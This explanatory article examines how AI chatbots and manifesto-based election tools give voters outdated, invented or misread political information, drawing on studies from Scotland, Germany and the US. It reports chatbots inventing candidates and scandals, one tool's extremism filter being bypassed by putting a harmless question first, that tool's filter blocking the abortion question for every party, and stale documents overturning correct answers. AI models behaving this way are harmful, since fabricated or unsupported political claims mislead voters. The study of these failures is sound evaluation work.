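| A fraud investigation into figures in the Scottish National Party (SNP) was still going on | Stale | It was true until police cleared them |
| Voters needed identification | Misplaced | The rule applies to British general elections, but not to elections to the Scottish Parliament |
| A candidate who did not exist | Invented | It was never true |
| An expenses scandal | Invented | It was never true |
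| A nepotism scandal | Invented | It was never true |
| The wrong election date | Unclear | It was never true of this election, but may belong to another |

Only one of the six is clearly out of date. The wrong election date is unlikely to come from old information, because Scottish Parliament elections take place in May on a fixed cycle, and the vote had not moved from a previously scheduled date that the model could have learned.

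The wrong advice on identification came from applying a newer rule too widely, though it looks like an out-of-date answer. Voters in Scotland have needed identification at general elections since the law of 2022, but they have never needed it to elect their own parliament. A model with older information would therefore have been less likely to make this mistake.

These six examples leave about 100 of the 109 faulty answers unsorted, possibly more, since one answer can contain several errors. The six are also a poor sample, because an invented scandal is more newsworthy than a candidate list with one name missing. Out-of-date answers may well be more common among the rest.

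Some answers about candidates are hard to judge because the test took place on 27 March, before there was an official list. Nominations for the Scottish election closed a few days later, at the start of April. A chatbot could have named someone whom a party had selected and later replaced. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the researchers compared the answer with, though an invented candidate would be an error regardless of the date.

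### A prominent newcomer

Low prominence helped to explain why chatbots in Hungary missed Tisza. Reform UK, by contrast, appears often in AI answers, although it won its first seats at a general election only in 2024. Robinson cites an analysis by the company Peec AI of 5,000 neutral prompts about British politics, in which Reform appeared in 88% of the AI Overviews. Its leader, Nigel Farage, was mentioned more often than Keir Starmer, who appeared in only 11% of ChatGPT's relevant answers.

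These answers seem to reflect recent coverage rather than out-of-date information, because a system that relied on text from 2022 would have treated Reform as a minor party. Facebook was the source they cited most often. An up-to-date answer can therefore still give voters a lopsided view of their options, which a newer knowledge cutoff would not correct.

### How many voters asked

Demos also commissioned a poll, *AI, elections and online misinformation*, for which Opinium surveyed 2,005 British adults online between 30 April and 6 May 2026, the week before the local and devolved elections. One in five had used a chatbot or an AI search service to find information about those elections, which Demos estimates is more than 10 million people. 47% worried about chatbots spreading inaccurate information about elections and candidates, and 49% did not trust chatbots on the subject.

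The share was about one in eight at the 2024 general election, according to *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute. Use has probably grown, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 2026 question included AI search, which people can use without choosing to, because Google puts its AI summaries at the top of the page. However, many people in England had no local election that year, which would have lowered the figure.

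Robinson reports a survey for the University of Strathclyde in which 7% of Scottish voters had used a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for, rising to 13% in the youngest group.

Multiplying the 20% who used AI by the 34.1% of answers with errors gives about 7%, but this is not a sound estimate of the share of adults who received false information. Few voters would have asked Replika, most would have asked more than one question, and the researchers chose questions about local candidates and controversies, on which chatbots do badly. A voter who asked how the Senedd's new voting system worked would probably have received a correct answer from any of the chatbots that BBC Wales tested.

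## Election tools that answer from party manifestos

Some election tools store the parties' current manifestos and give the model relevant passages with each question, rather than relying on what it learned in training. The developers then know the date of the text used for each answer. But a tool can still fetch the wrong passage or misinterpret the text, and a manifesto can go out of date.

Before the federal election of 23 February 2025, Germany had two tools that answered from party manifestos. Five students from Munich and Cambridge launched wahl.chat a few weeks before the vote. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Wahl.chat*, a description by the Technical University of Munich. WAHLWEISE, from a company in Thuringia, started with the 2024 state elections and used Meta's Llama.

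### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a voter asked one of these tools in February 2025 whether the Christian Democrats wanted to keep the debt brake, Germany's constitutional borrowing limit.

An election tool can end up with an old document when its developers collect the manifestos, because parties often publish drafts or short versions before the final text. The code published by wahl.chat includes the web address of a short BSW manifesto dated 21 December 2024, but the party didn't adopt its full programme until January 2025. A date in the file name makes such versions easier to find and replace. The Danish chatbot AI ValgChat FV26 uses parties' principle programmes, which set out their long-term values. A party may keep the same principle programme for many years, so the document can lack recent policy changes.

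Next, the software splits each manifesto into passages. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which extracted party positions from manifestos in a similar way, tried passages of 750, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) and found that the size rarely affected the results. A cut in the wrong place can still separate a promise from its exception. If one passage ends with "we will keep the debt brake" and the next begins with "except for defence", a tool that fetches only one of them gives only part of the policy.

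An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. When the voter asks a question, the software turns that into a vector too and measures how close it is to each passage. For vectors of length 1, a common measure is to multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question is (0.6, 0.8), a passage on the debt brake is (0.8, 0.6) and one on tax cuts is (1, 0), the similarities are

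0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60.

The software fetches the closest passages, perhaps five out of several hundred. It can miss the right one if the party wrote about "sound public finances" without naming the debt brake, or if several passages on budgets and taxes score higher. Closeness also depends mostly on the subject, so "keep the debt brake" and "abolish the debt brake" have similar vectors, and the model has to work out the party's position from the text.

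The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung tried to reduce the number of relevant passages its own assistant missed during the 2025 election. The software rewrote a broad question as several narrower ones, searched by keyword as well as by vector, and then scored the passages it found (Hagemeister, 2025). A keyword search for "Schuldenbremse" (debt brake) would find every passage that contains the word.

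Finally, the software gives the model the passages, the question and its instructions. *Polistemics* (2026), a study of AI as a source of political information, numbers the passages so the model can tell them apart, and inserts a fixed message when the search finds nothing. The model then writes an answer and links it to the passages. Parti-Chat, a Norwegian tool, links its answers to the page of the party programme.

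At this last step, if the passages don't settle the question, the model may fill the gap with what it learned in training. For the debt brake, that would include years of articles about the Christian Democrats defending it. WAHLWEISE's developers replaced the parties' names with aliases. Martin Schiele, who runs the company, said in heise's *Electorally* that this was meant to hide which party's programme the model was processing, and that his team had revised the instructions sixty to seventy times. A model may still recognise a party from its policies.

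A link to the manifesto passage lets the voter check the answer. The passage may exist and still not support the conclusion the model drew from it.

### The Dortmund test

Shortly before the election, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, compared both tools with the parties' official answers in the Wahl-O-Mat. They asked about all 38 statements and five parties: the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens, the Free Democrats (FDP), the Christian Democrats and the AfD. One prompt asked whether the party was neutral, in favour or against. The other asked only whether it agreed or not. This gave

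38 statements × 5 parties × 2 prompts = 380 checks per tool.

Any answer that differed from the official one counted as a deviation. By this measure, wahl.chat deviated in 25% of cases and WAHLWEISE in 54%.

For wahl.chat, the published rates make it possible to separate contradictions from milder differences.

| wahl.chat's answer | Share | Approximate number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the party's | 75% | 285 |
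| Different, with "neutral" on one side | 19.5% | 74 |
| Opposite to the party's | 5.5% | 21 |

The 21 opposite answers could seriously mislead voters. The FDP, for example, agreed that people should still be allowed to install heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels. wahl.chat replied to both prompts that the party might oppose this. Its explanation was that the FDP wanted to promote climate-friendly technology and would therefore reject the *exclusive* use of fossil fuels in new heating. The model seems to have misread a question about what the law should allow as one about what everyone should install, an error that a newer document would not have prevented.

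In another case, the two prompts led to opposite answers about the AfD's position on automated facial recognition at railway stations. One answer relied on the party's call to limit surveillance, and the other on its demand for modern search technology for the police. Both demands may have been in the manifesto, in which case the answer depended on which one the model treated as decisive.

WAHLWEISE's result depended far more on the wording of the prompt. Of the 190 combinations of party and statement, 99 changed from "agree" or "neutral" under the three-option prompt to "disagree" under the yes-or-no prompt, and none changed in the other direction. A "no" can mean either that the party opposes the statement or that the passages contain no evidence that it agrees.

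When asked whether the SPD supported further military aid to Ukraine, WAHLWEISE answered no, on the grounds that the party's programme took no clear position on military support. But the programme explicitly promised this aid. The tool had probably missed the passage, and the yes-or-no prompt led it to wrongly treat a missing position as opposition.

### What may inflate the deviations

A tool that answers only from manifestos cannot give a position that a party never put in its manifesto. Schiele raised this problem in 2024, before the Dortmund test. His team used Wahl-O-Mat questions as a guide when building WAHLWEISE but did not always find a concrete answer in the manifestos. If the manifestos left 15% of the positions open and a tool correctly reported this every time, it would deviate from the official answers in up to 15% of cases without making a mistake.

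Dormuth and colleagues counted WAHLWEISE's answers as neutral when it reported no clear position, lacked context or refused to reply. The tool's filter blocked the statement on abortion for every party, which accounts for 10 of the 380 checks. Refusals are a drawback for voters, but they don't misrepresent a party.

The official answers are also an imperfect standard. The Greens agreed with the statement that Germany should work to abolish higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. But their explanation, reprinted in TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025), backed the European Commission in its negotiations with China and accepted tariffs as a last resort. wahl.chat first inferred that the party was probably against abolishing them. Two days later it replied that the material contained no explicit position. TU Dortmund's press release (2025) treats both answers as wrong, but the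 later one seems a fair reading of the passages wahl.chat cited.

The true error rate for wahl.chat is therefore probably between 5.5%, the share of opposite answers, and 25%, the share of all answers that deviated. To narrow this range, a person would have to read the manifestos and record which of the 190 positions they make clear. A "neutral" answer would then count as an error only where the manifesto was clear.

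None of the errors the study describes clearly came from out-of-date information. The parties had written their programmes for this election, and the researchers finished the comparison by 13 February. Most of the examples look like missed passages or unsupported conclusions.

Other answers were invented. WAHLWEISE blocked 43 of 54 terms connected with extremism when the researchers asked for the parties' views on them. But it answered when they put a harmless question about education first and then asked which party was most likely to share a group's values. It linked the FDP to a banned far-right group because both were supposedly "liberal and cosmopolitan".

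The day after TU Dortmund published its findings, Euronews ran Huber (2025), *German AI chatbot seeks to make it easier for voters to decide*, an interview with Michel Schimpf, one of wahl.chat's developers. Schimpf admitted that some things did not work well yet and stressed that users could open the sources with one click. He did not discuss the Dortmund test. The team planned to add politicians' speeches, and the tool already cost about €500 a day to run.

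When Dormuth and colleagues repeated some checks between 18 and 21 February, they could not reproduce all their results, especially for wahl.chat. They could not tell whether the developers had updated the tool during the campaign or whether the model's answers varied from one run to the next. Their figures cover two tools over two weeks, and the models those tools used are now old.

### How much the right passage helps

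An earlier experiment measured how much accuracy depends on finding the right text. In *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, Chalkidis (2024) tested two open models from the French company Mistral with and without extra information. The questions came from the 30 statements in EU&I, a voting advice application for the 2024 European election. He asked about 27 parties: the five most popular in each of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, and seven Europe-wide parties.

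The models had to predict whether each party agreed or disagreed. They answered directly from memory, after writing a summary of the party from memory, with pages from a web search, or with a passage that experts had chosen to justify the party's official answer.

| Information available to the model | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 76% | 82% |
| Memory and web search | About 84% | About 85% |
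| Memory, after summarising it first | 77% | 84% |
| Passage chosen by experts | 91% | 91% |

When given the experts' passage, the smaller model did as well as the larger one. Mixtral made about a sixth fewer errors with web search than from memory, and half as many with the experts' passage, so most of the possible improvement depended on finding the right text.

Real tools are unlikely to reach 91% accuracy, because the experts had picked each passage to support a known answer. A tool has to find its passages without knowing the answer, and sometimes no clear passage exists. Even with the experts' passages, the models got 9% of the answers wrong, either because they misread the text or because it was ambiguous.

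Chalkidis also tried a small collection of only the manifestos of the seven Europe-wide parties. With it, Mixtral's accuracy was just 1.5 percentage points higher than with the open web. He read the passages the search returned and found that they were not always highly relevant. Restricting a tool to official documents keeps out old news articles and false claims, but the search can still return an irrelevant page from the correct manifesto.

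He warns that web search can also return outdated information, because many systems search a stored copy of the web that may lack the latest manifestos and interviews. The experiment doesn't show how many errors this caused. Both models date from December 2023, so their scores are only of historical interest, but a model that hasn't learned a party's new position still needs the right passage.

### Advice from Gemini without manifestos

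Many voters will ask a general assistant rather than look for an election tool. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested how good an assistant's voting advice would have been for 6,022 people who voted in the February 2025 German election.

In a large survey after the election, the voters had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate protection, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 voters and asked it to recommend a party to each person. They left out the voters' age, education and party loyalties, and supplied no manifestos.

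They then measured how well each voter matched each party. The parties' positions came from the 2024 round of the Chapel Hill expert survey. The score for a party is

−(sum of importance × distance between voter and party, over the three issues),

so a perfect match scores 0 and a poor one is strongly negative. Consider an invented voter at 4, 9 and 7 on the three scales, with importance ratings of 2, 5 and 3. Party A stands at 5, 8 and 7, and party B at 8, 10 and 9. The scores are

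A: −(2 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 0) = −7

B: −(2 × 4 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 2) = −19.

If this person had voted for B and Gemini recommended A, the advice would have improved the match by 12 points.

Gemini's advice would have improved the match for just over half of the voters and worsened it for just over 12%. For most of the rest, it recommended the party they had chosen. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to being about one and a half points closer to the party on an issue of the highest importance. Voters with little interest in politics or little formal education gained the most.

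People also vote on other issues, on candidates and on a party's record in government, none of which the score covers, so these figures don't mean that half of the voters chose the wrong party. The more demanding comparison is with the party that would have scored best for each voter, which the researchers call the expert model. By that standard, Gemini recommended a less suitable party to 32% of voters.

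When Gemini chose the wrong party, it usually chose one on the correct side of politics. It recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 19% under the expert model, and the Left to under 2% instead of 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose best match was the Christian Democrats or the FDP.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may be more prominent in the training text, or that Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. The second possibility could result from outdated knowledge. Angela Merkel, whose government admitted large numbers of refugees in 2015, led Germany until 2021, and the Christian Democrats later took a harder line. If Gemini still placed the party roughly where it stood under Merkel, it would send too many opponents of immigration to the AfD. Asking Gemini to place each party on the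 three scales would test this. Outdated knowledge would not explain why Gemini neglected the Left, because the Left is an old party.

The researchers note that Gemini is unlikely to know about promises made during the campaign unless it searches. But its cutoff was only weeks before this election, so this was a mild test of that problem. The expert survey dates from 2024, so it would also miss a late change of policy.

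### The debt brake after the election

A manifesto tool can find the right passage, interpret it correctly and still give a voter outdated information, because a party can change its policy after publishing its manifesto. The Christian Democrats, for example, changed their policy on borrowing less than a month after the election.

*Politikwechsel für Deutschland* (2025) was the joint manifesto of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU). It committed the parties to the debt brake, according to a summary in Particle.news' *CDU and CSU Unveil Election Platform*. The brake limits the federal government's structural deficit, which excludes the effects of the economic cycle, to 0.35% of GDP.

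Three days after the election, the rival FDP accused the CDU leader Friedrich Merz of considering a reform with the outgoing parliament, in a statement titled *Grundgesetz nicht aus Koalitionskalkül ändern* (2025). In early March, the CDU/CSU and the SPD agreed on a reform. The record of the Bundestag (2025), the German parliament, shows that their parliamentary groups introduced the bill themselves and requested the session for its first reading.

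The Bundestag held the final readings on 18 March. EPICENTER's *Schuldenbremse* (2025) reports that the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens passed the reform together. The reform exempted defence and some other security spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake's borrowing limit, allowed the states to run small deficits and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection, financed by borrowing outside that limit.

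Suppose that the voter from February asked the same question again on 19 March. A tool could give several answers.

| Answer on 19 March 2025 | What is right or wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The CDU/CSU wants to keep the debt brake." | True in a narrow sense, because the brake remained in the constitution, but it hides the new exemptions |
| "The CDU/CSU has abandoned the debt brake." | False, because the limit still applied to other spending |
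| "In its manifesto for the February 2025 election, the CDU/CSU promised to keep the debt brake. On 18 March it voted to keep the brake but exempt much defence spending and a new infrastructure fund." | Accurate, and the voter can see what changed |

The Wahl-O-Mat asked whether Germany should keep the debt brake in its constitution, and the party could have given the same answer before and after the reform. But a voter who asked whether the party wanted to *loosen* the brake would need a different answer in March. A tester who checked only the Wahl-O-Mat statement would miss the change.

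A tool that answers only from manifestos would stay out of date for years after a party changed its position, because parties normally write a new federal manifesto only for the next election. Replacing the old pledge with the latest vote would not solve this, because voters may want to know what the party promised to judge whether it kept its word, and the manifesto is still the correct source for that. An answer that gives both the pledge and the vote, with their dates, serves these voters as well as those who want to know the party's current policy.

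To give such answers, a tool needs one collection of manifestos and another of later bills, votes and party decisions. Each passage needs a date and a label for its type, so that the model doesn't mistake a party's old promise for a recent decision. When a question is about the present, the tool should search both collections. If it finds nothing newer than the manifesto, its answer can include the manifesto's date and a note that the tool has no later documents on the subject.

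Parts of this already existed in 2025. heise's *Bundestag election* reports that wahl.chat users could read a party's manifesto position on a subject and then ask how the party had recently voted on it. The tool also used the search service Perplexity to add news and other outside sources. But a voter who did not request the extra information would have seen only the manifesto position.

*Real-O-Mat*, from the German transparency organisation FragDenStaat, compares users' views with how parties voted in parliament rather than with their manifestos. It had versions for the state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Berlin in September 2026. It covers only parties that sat in the outgoing parliament, which excludes new parties.

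Votes can also mislead, because a party may support a bill to form or keep a coalition, or oppose one because of a single clause. The CDU/CSU's vote in March 2025 shows what it was prepared to pass with the SPD and the Greens, but it might have acted differently with a majority of its own. A tool should therefore report that the party voted for the exemptions and make no claim about its motives without a source.

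Adding parties' later conduct also makes a tool harder to keep neutral. Every party has a manifesto, but parties in government make many more decisions that might contradict their manifestos. If the developers pick the examples themselves, they could make one party look less reliable than another. They could reduce this risk by publishing a rule in advance, such as including every recorded vote on a subject covered by the manifesto, and applying it to all parties. This would take more work than storing the manifestos, and a small team that already struggles to pay for its model might not manage it.

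## An experiment on conflicts between documents and a model's memory

If a party has changed its position, the manifesto passage that an election tool gives a model can conflict with what the model learned about the party in training. It is hard to tell from deployed tools how models handle this conflict, because a wrong answer may simply mean that the search missed the right passage. *Polistemics*, a benchmark from July 2026, avoids this problem by leaving out the search. The researchers supplied the evidence themselves and altered it in controlled ways.

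### One question under six conditions

The evidence comes from the Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer, questionnaires for the 2025 national elections in which parties explain their answers in a few sentences. The researchers had a language model rewrite each explanation as a passage of four to six sentences that opens with a plain statement of the party's position. This produced 245 German passages from seven parties and 240 Dutch passages from eight.

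GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then answered questions about the parties' positions. The prompt told them to use and cite the supplied text and to say so if it did not contain the answer, but did not forbid them to use their memory.

One German statement was that Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily, and the CDU/CSU agreed. The table shows this item in the baseline and the five altered conditions. The study prints only the baseline and vague passages, but its rules determine what the others would contain. The scores are averages across all German items and all three models.

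| Condition | Evidence about the CDU/CSU | Good answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A passage that clearly supports military aid | The party supports it | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage among four similar ones on other parties or subjects | The party supports it | Within a point of 97% |
| Counterfactual | Only a passage that opposes the aid | The party opposes it, according to the passage | Within a point of 97% |
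| Absent | A note that there are no documents | The evidence is missing | 86% |
| Vague | A passage that calls peace in Europe a top priority but neither supports nor rejects the aid | The passage leaves the position open | 85% |
| Contradictory | The baseline passage and one that opposes the aid | The passages conflict | 80% |

The opposing passages were real arguments from other parties, with the CDU/CSU's name put in. For the contradictory condition, the researchers borrowed from the opponent whose other positions were closest to the party's, so that the conflict would be hard to dismiss. For the counterfactual condition, they chose the most distant opponent. They measured distance by counting "disagree" as 0, "neutral" as 0.5 and "agree" as 1, and averaging the differences. If two parties' answers to four statements were 1, 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, 0, 0, 1, the distance would be

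(0 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375.

### What the scores measure

The percentages combine three qualities, so they are not shares of correct answers. Faithfulness means the answer represents the evidence accurately and adds nothing to it. Impartiality means the answer neither praises nor criticises the party, and does not sharpen or soften the party's language. Epistemic calibration means the answer's confidence fits the evidence.

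Three smaller models, from Google, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, judged each answer by majority vote, using yes-or-no questions such as whether it added claims or mentioned gaps in the evidence. Each condition's score is the average of the three qualities, except in the absent condition, where only calibration counts.

Impartiality averaged 98% in Germany, which hides some of the weakness elsewhere. If it was also 98% in the contradictory condition, the average for faithfulness and calibration there was only

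(3 × 80 − 98) / 2 = 71%.

No person checked the judges' decisions. The judges usually agreed with one another, but they could all miss the same errors. The scoring also treats a small unsupported detail and an invented main argument as equally serious. Each model answered each item only once, so the results don't show how much a model's answers to the same item vary. The Dutch test, which served as a replication, gave higher scores but ranked the models and the conditions in the same order.

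### Clear documents

The counterfactual result is the most encouraging for parties that have changed, because the models usually reported the position in the passage, even when it contradicted what they had probably learned about the party.

The models did soften the language more often in this condition. The pass rate on the question about softening fell by about 13 points. That question is one of five on one of three qualities, so the fall lowered the overall score by about 13 / 15 = 0.9 points. This accounts for nearly all of the possible drop in the overall score, which suggests that the models reported the unexpected positions about as accurately as the real ones.

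A different test supports the same conclusion. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models how much Japanese and South Korean parties had emphasised various issues in their manifestos. Answering from memory, the models chose the correct level out of four in 22.4% of cases, whereas always choosing the same level would have been correct in 37.9%. When the prompt included the correct levels, the models were right in 95.6% of cases.

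A model that has learned a party's old position will therefore probably report the new position if it receives a document that states it clearly. Real documents are often less clear than these passages, which all began with the position. The same tendency means that a model may repeat an outdated manifesto even when it has learned that the party has since changed its position.

### Missing documents

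Without evidence, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position. Claude and Qwen almost always mentioned that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway.

The scores give a rough estimate of how often the models answered from memory. The judges here asked whether each answer avoided a definite position, whether it mentioned the missing evidence, and whether it avoided outside knowledge. Claude scored 83%, so it failed about half a question per answer on average (3 × 0.17 = 0.51). It therefore answered from memory about a quarter of the time if each such answer failed two questions, or about half the time if each failed only one. Qwen scored 74%, so the same calculation gives a range of roughly 40% to 80%.

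When the models did answer from memory, 93% of Claude's answers and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. Both figures are well above the best closed-book score of 67% that Dalerci and colleagues reported, but this experiment used newer models, left out tiny parties, and let the models decline when they were unsure.

The researchers also point out that both models' knowledge cutoffs were close to the elections. Memory would do worse if many parties had changed since the cutoff. Suppose that 15% of the positions had reversed and that the model had learned none of the changes. Ignoring neutral positions, a match rate of 93% would fall to

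0.85 × 93% + 0.15 × 7% = 80%.

Some of the wrong answers would be out of date, and the model would be unable to identify them. A note that the documents contain no answer gives the voter a reason to be careful, but it would be more useful with the approximate date of the model's information.

### Vague and contradictory documents

When the passage was vague, the model told the user about the passage's limits in only 61% of answers. It added claims that were not in the passage in 24% of answers and misrepresented the passage in 19%. For the Ukraine item, a model might answer that the CDU/CSU supports military aid and cite a passage that never commits the party to it.

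That answer would happen to be true. But parties sometimes abandon a promise by replacing it with vaguer wording, and a model could then read the old promise into the new text. The citation would make the outdated answer look current, and a voter would have to read the cited passage closely to notice the error.

The study cannot establish how many of the added claims came from memory. The judges counted the use of outside knowledge only if an answer stated or implied it, and hardly any answers did. When the researchers repeated the test with labels such as "Party A" in place of the real names, faithfulness and calibration improved slightly for most parties, which suggests that memory played a small part.

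The contradictory condition is closest to a search that returns both an old and a new manifesto. On the German items, GPT and Qwen often gave the position from the first passage and left out the second. Claude referred to both but did not fully explain either. The first passage tended to contain the party's real position, so GPT and Qwen may have used it because it came first or because it matched their memory. Swapping the passages would help show which explanation is right. The preference for the first passage did not appear in the Dutch test.

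### Strong and weak party priors

Some errors were more common for certain parties, and the researchers attribute this to party priors. A party prior is what a model predicts a party will say, based on its training, before it is given any evidence.

A strong prior may help a model detect that two passages conflict, but it may also make the model more likely to answer without evidence. Without documents, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the Left (Die Linke) than on the other German parties because it answered from memory so often. The same thing happened with the Dutch Socialist Party and the far-right PVV.

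When a model has weak prior knowledge of a party, it may be less likely to detect a conflict between documents. The models typically merged contradictory passages about BSW and the Dutch farmers' party BBB, both fairly new, into a single position. For example, if one passage supported military aid and another opposed it, the model might answer that the party accepts aid under strict conditions, which neither passage said. Weak prior knowledge also had an advantage, because without documents, Claude and Qwen relied on memory less for BSW than for any other German party.

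This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The models also handled contradictory passages about the CDU/CSU poorly, although it must have featured heavily in their training text. The researchers suggest that how sharply a party's positions are defined may matter too. The results for anonymous parties don't fit the account well either. A model can have no prior for "Party A", so if weak priors make unclear evidence harder to recognise, hiding the names should have made the answers about vague passages worse. Instead, the answers became slightly better for most parties and clearly worse only for BSW, with GPT and Qwen.

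The BSW results are based on 17 of the 38 statements, because the party had not explained its other answers. One answer therefore changes a model's pass rate on one of the judges' questions by about six percentage points. The topics of those 17 statements may also have been harder.

The researchers inferred the priors from these patterns and did not measure them. Testers could measure them by adapting an older experiment. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) had models rate 200 political statements, each shown once without a party name and once with each of four Austrian parties' names. Testers could show a model the same vague passage under each German party's name. Any differences between the answers would come from the name or from random variation, which repeated runs would reveal.

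A model's prior may also include a party's reputation but not its actual policy. Attia and Chudziak's models were poor at placing a party on a scale, but they named the party that put the most emphasis on an issue in 58% of cases, against 22% for the best fixed guess. The prior may include the fact that the Left cares more about welfare than the Free Democrats do, but not what either party promises. This is useful while parties behave as expected, but misleading when a party breaks with its reputation.

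### Outdated documents outside politics

Research on other subjects shows how often models follow a document that is wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) changed facts in documents on topics such as drug doses and sports records. When GPT-4o could answer correctly without the document but was given a wrong one, it adopted the document's answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. Models were more likely to keep their own answer when they were confident in it or when the document's answer was very different. Neither tendency would offer much protection against an old party promise, which sounds plausible because the party really made it.

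Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance or rules had changed. GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 92% of the questions it received from memory. A single outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

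With a neutral prompt, an outdated document overturned 30% of one small open model's correct answers and 37% of another's. With a prompt to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. An election tool that instructs its model to rely on a party's manifesto may therefore increase the harm from an old manifesto.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. In each of 50 cases, they gave four open models the same old document twice and changed only the supposed date of the question. The document was still valid on the first date but outdated on the second. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also gave the date the guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. By analogy, a note that a party replaced a promise in February 2024 would help more than the date of the manifesto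 alone. But parties seldom announce such a date, so someone would have to decide when a promise stopped applying.

These experiments used one document at a time. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave models current and outdated passages together, with dates and an instruction to prefer the latest information. Llama 3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly when it had the right passage and two irrelevant ones. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one cut this to 81% and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers from 4% to 14%.

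The order of the passages also mattered. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama did better when the newest came first (90% against 75%), while the smaller Qwen 2.5-7B did better when it came last (70% against 42%). A developer therefore can't solve the problem by choosing one order for all models. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) found that models could do worse with a mixture of old and new text than with no documents.

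The newest models seem much better at handling such conflicts. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, for example one from before and one from after an athlete changed teams. Each version carried its last revision date and a supposed collection date. The researchers then swapped the collection dates, which should not affect the answer.

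The swap badly misled the older open models. Qwen2.5-72B gave the newer answer 77% of the time when the newer version had the same collection date as the question, but only 28% when the older version had it. Similarly, a tool that downloads a 2021 manifesto and labels it with today's date could make the manifesto look current. The swap hardly affected GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which gave the older answer alone in about 1–2% of cases. Without the pages, they gave the newer answer in at most 22% of cases, so their memory doesn't explain this result. But a party's statement often doesn't settle a question the way a page listing an athlete's team does.

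### The missing test

None of these studies gave models a party's own old and new statements with their dates. The contradictory condition in *Polistemics* came close, but its passages had no dates, and one of them came from another party. A good answer in that condition had to report both positions and point out the conflict.

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) distinguish sources that disagree because opinions differ from sources that disagree because some are outdated. If opinions differ, the model should present both sides neutrally. If a source is outdated, the model should give the newer information and may mention the old. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to 74% of the questions where a source was outdated or simply false. When it failed on outdated sources, it often hedged or listed several possible answers. Such a list would be little help to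 a voter who asks about a party's current policy.

One item could pair Labour's 2021 promise of £28 billion a year for green projects with its 2024 manifesto, which promised a much smaller sum. The newer text should not mention the earlier promise, since that would reveal which came first.

| Statements supplied | Good answer about current policy | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| None | Declines, or gives a remembered position with its date | Presents the 2021 promise as current |
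| 2021 only | Gives the promise and its date, and notes that nothing newer is available | Presents the promise as current |
| 2024 only | Gives the smaller sum | Repeats £28 billion from memory |
| Both, with dates | Gives the smaller sum, perhaps with the earlier promise | Gives only the old promise, or treats both as current |
| Both, without dates | Gives both sums and admits that the order is unclear | Chooses one without explanation |

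Testers would show the two statements in both orders and ask each question several times. In another version, they would swap the dates. A model that uses the dates should then give £28 billion as the current policy, while one that still gives the smaller sum is probably relying on memory. As in a closed-book test, some questions should cover positions that have not changed. People should check a sample of the scores.

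A precise result would require many such reversals. If a model gave the old position for 10 of 100 party reversals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 18%. Once the results were clear, testers could repeat the questions with live search to find out how often the newer statement reaches the model.

The hardest items would combine a clear old promise with a vague new statement. *FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark for the software that ranks search results, similarly includes some passages that are current but don't answer the question and others that answer it with outdated facts. For example, a party might have promised in 2021 to abolish university fees but now want only "a fair system of student finance". The new statement neither repeats nor withdraws the promise. A good answer would give both statements with their dates and say that the party's current position on fees is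 unclear. The results for vague passages in *Polistemics* suggest that models would often give a more definite answer.

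## Voting rules and candidate lists in the United States

Outdated answers about American voting rules are easier to identify than those about party policies, because rule changes usually have an official text and a date. Voters also act directly on these answers, so a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting.

### Why the rules go out of date

Besides differing by state and county, American voting rules often change. Legislatures amend them between elections, and courts strike some of them down. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put voters' questions to six chatbots in June 2026. Some of the answers gave these old rules:

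| State | Outdated answer | Rule in 2026 | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The primary is on 4 August | It is on 21 July | The state moved the date in early 2026 |
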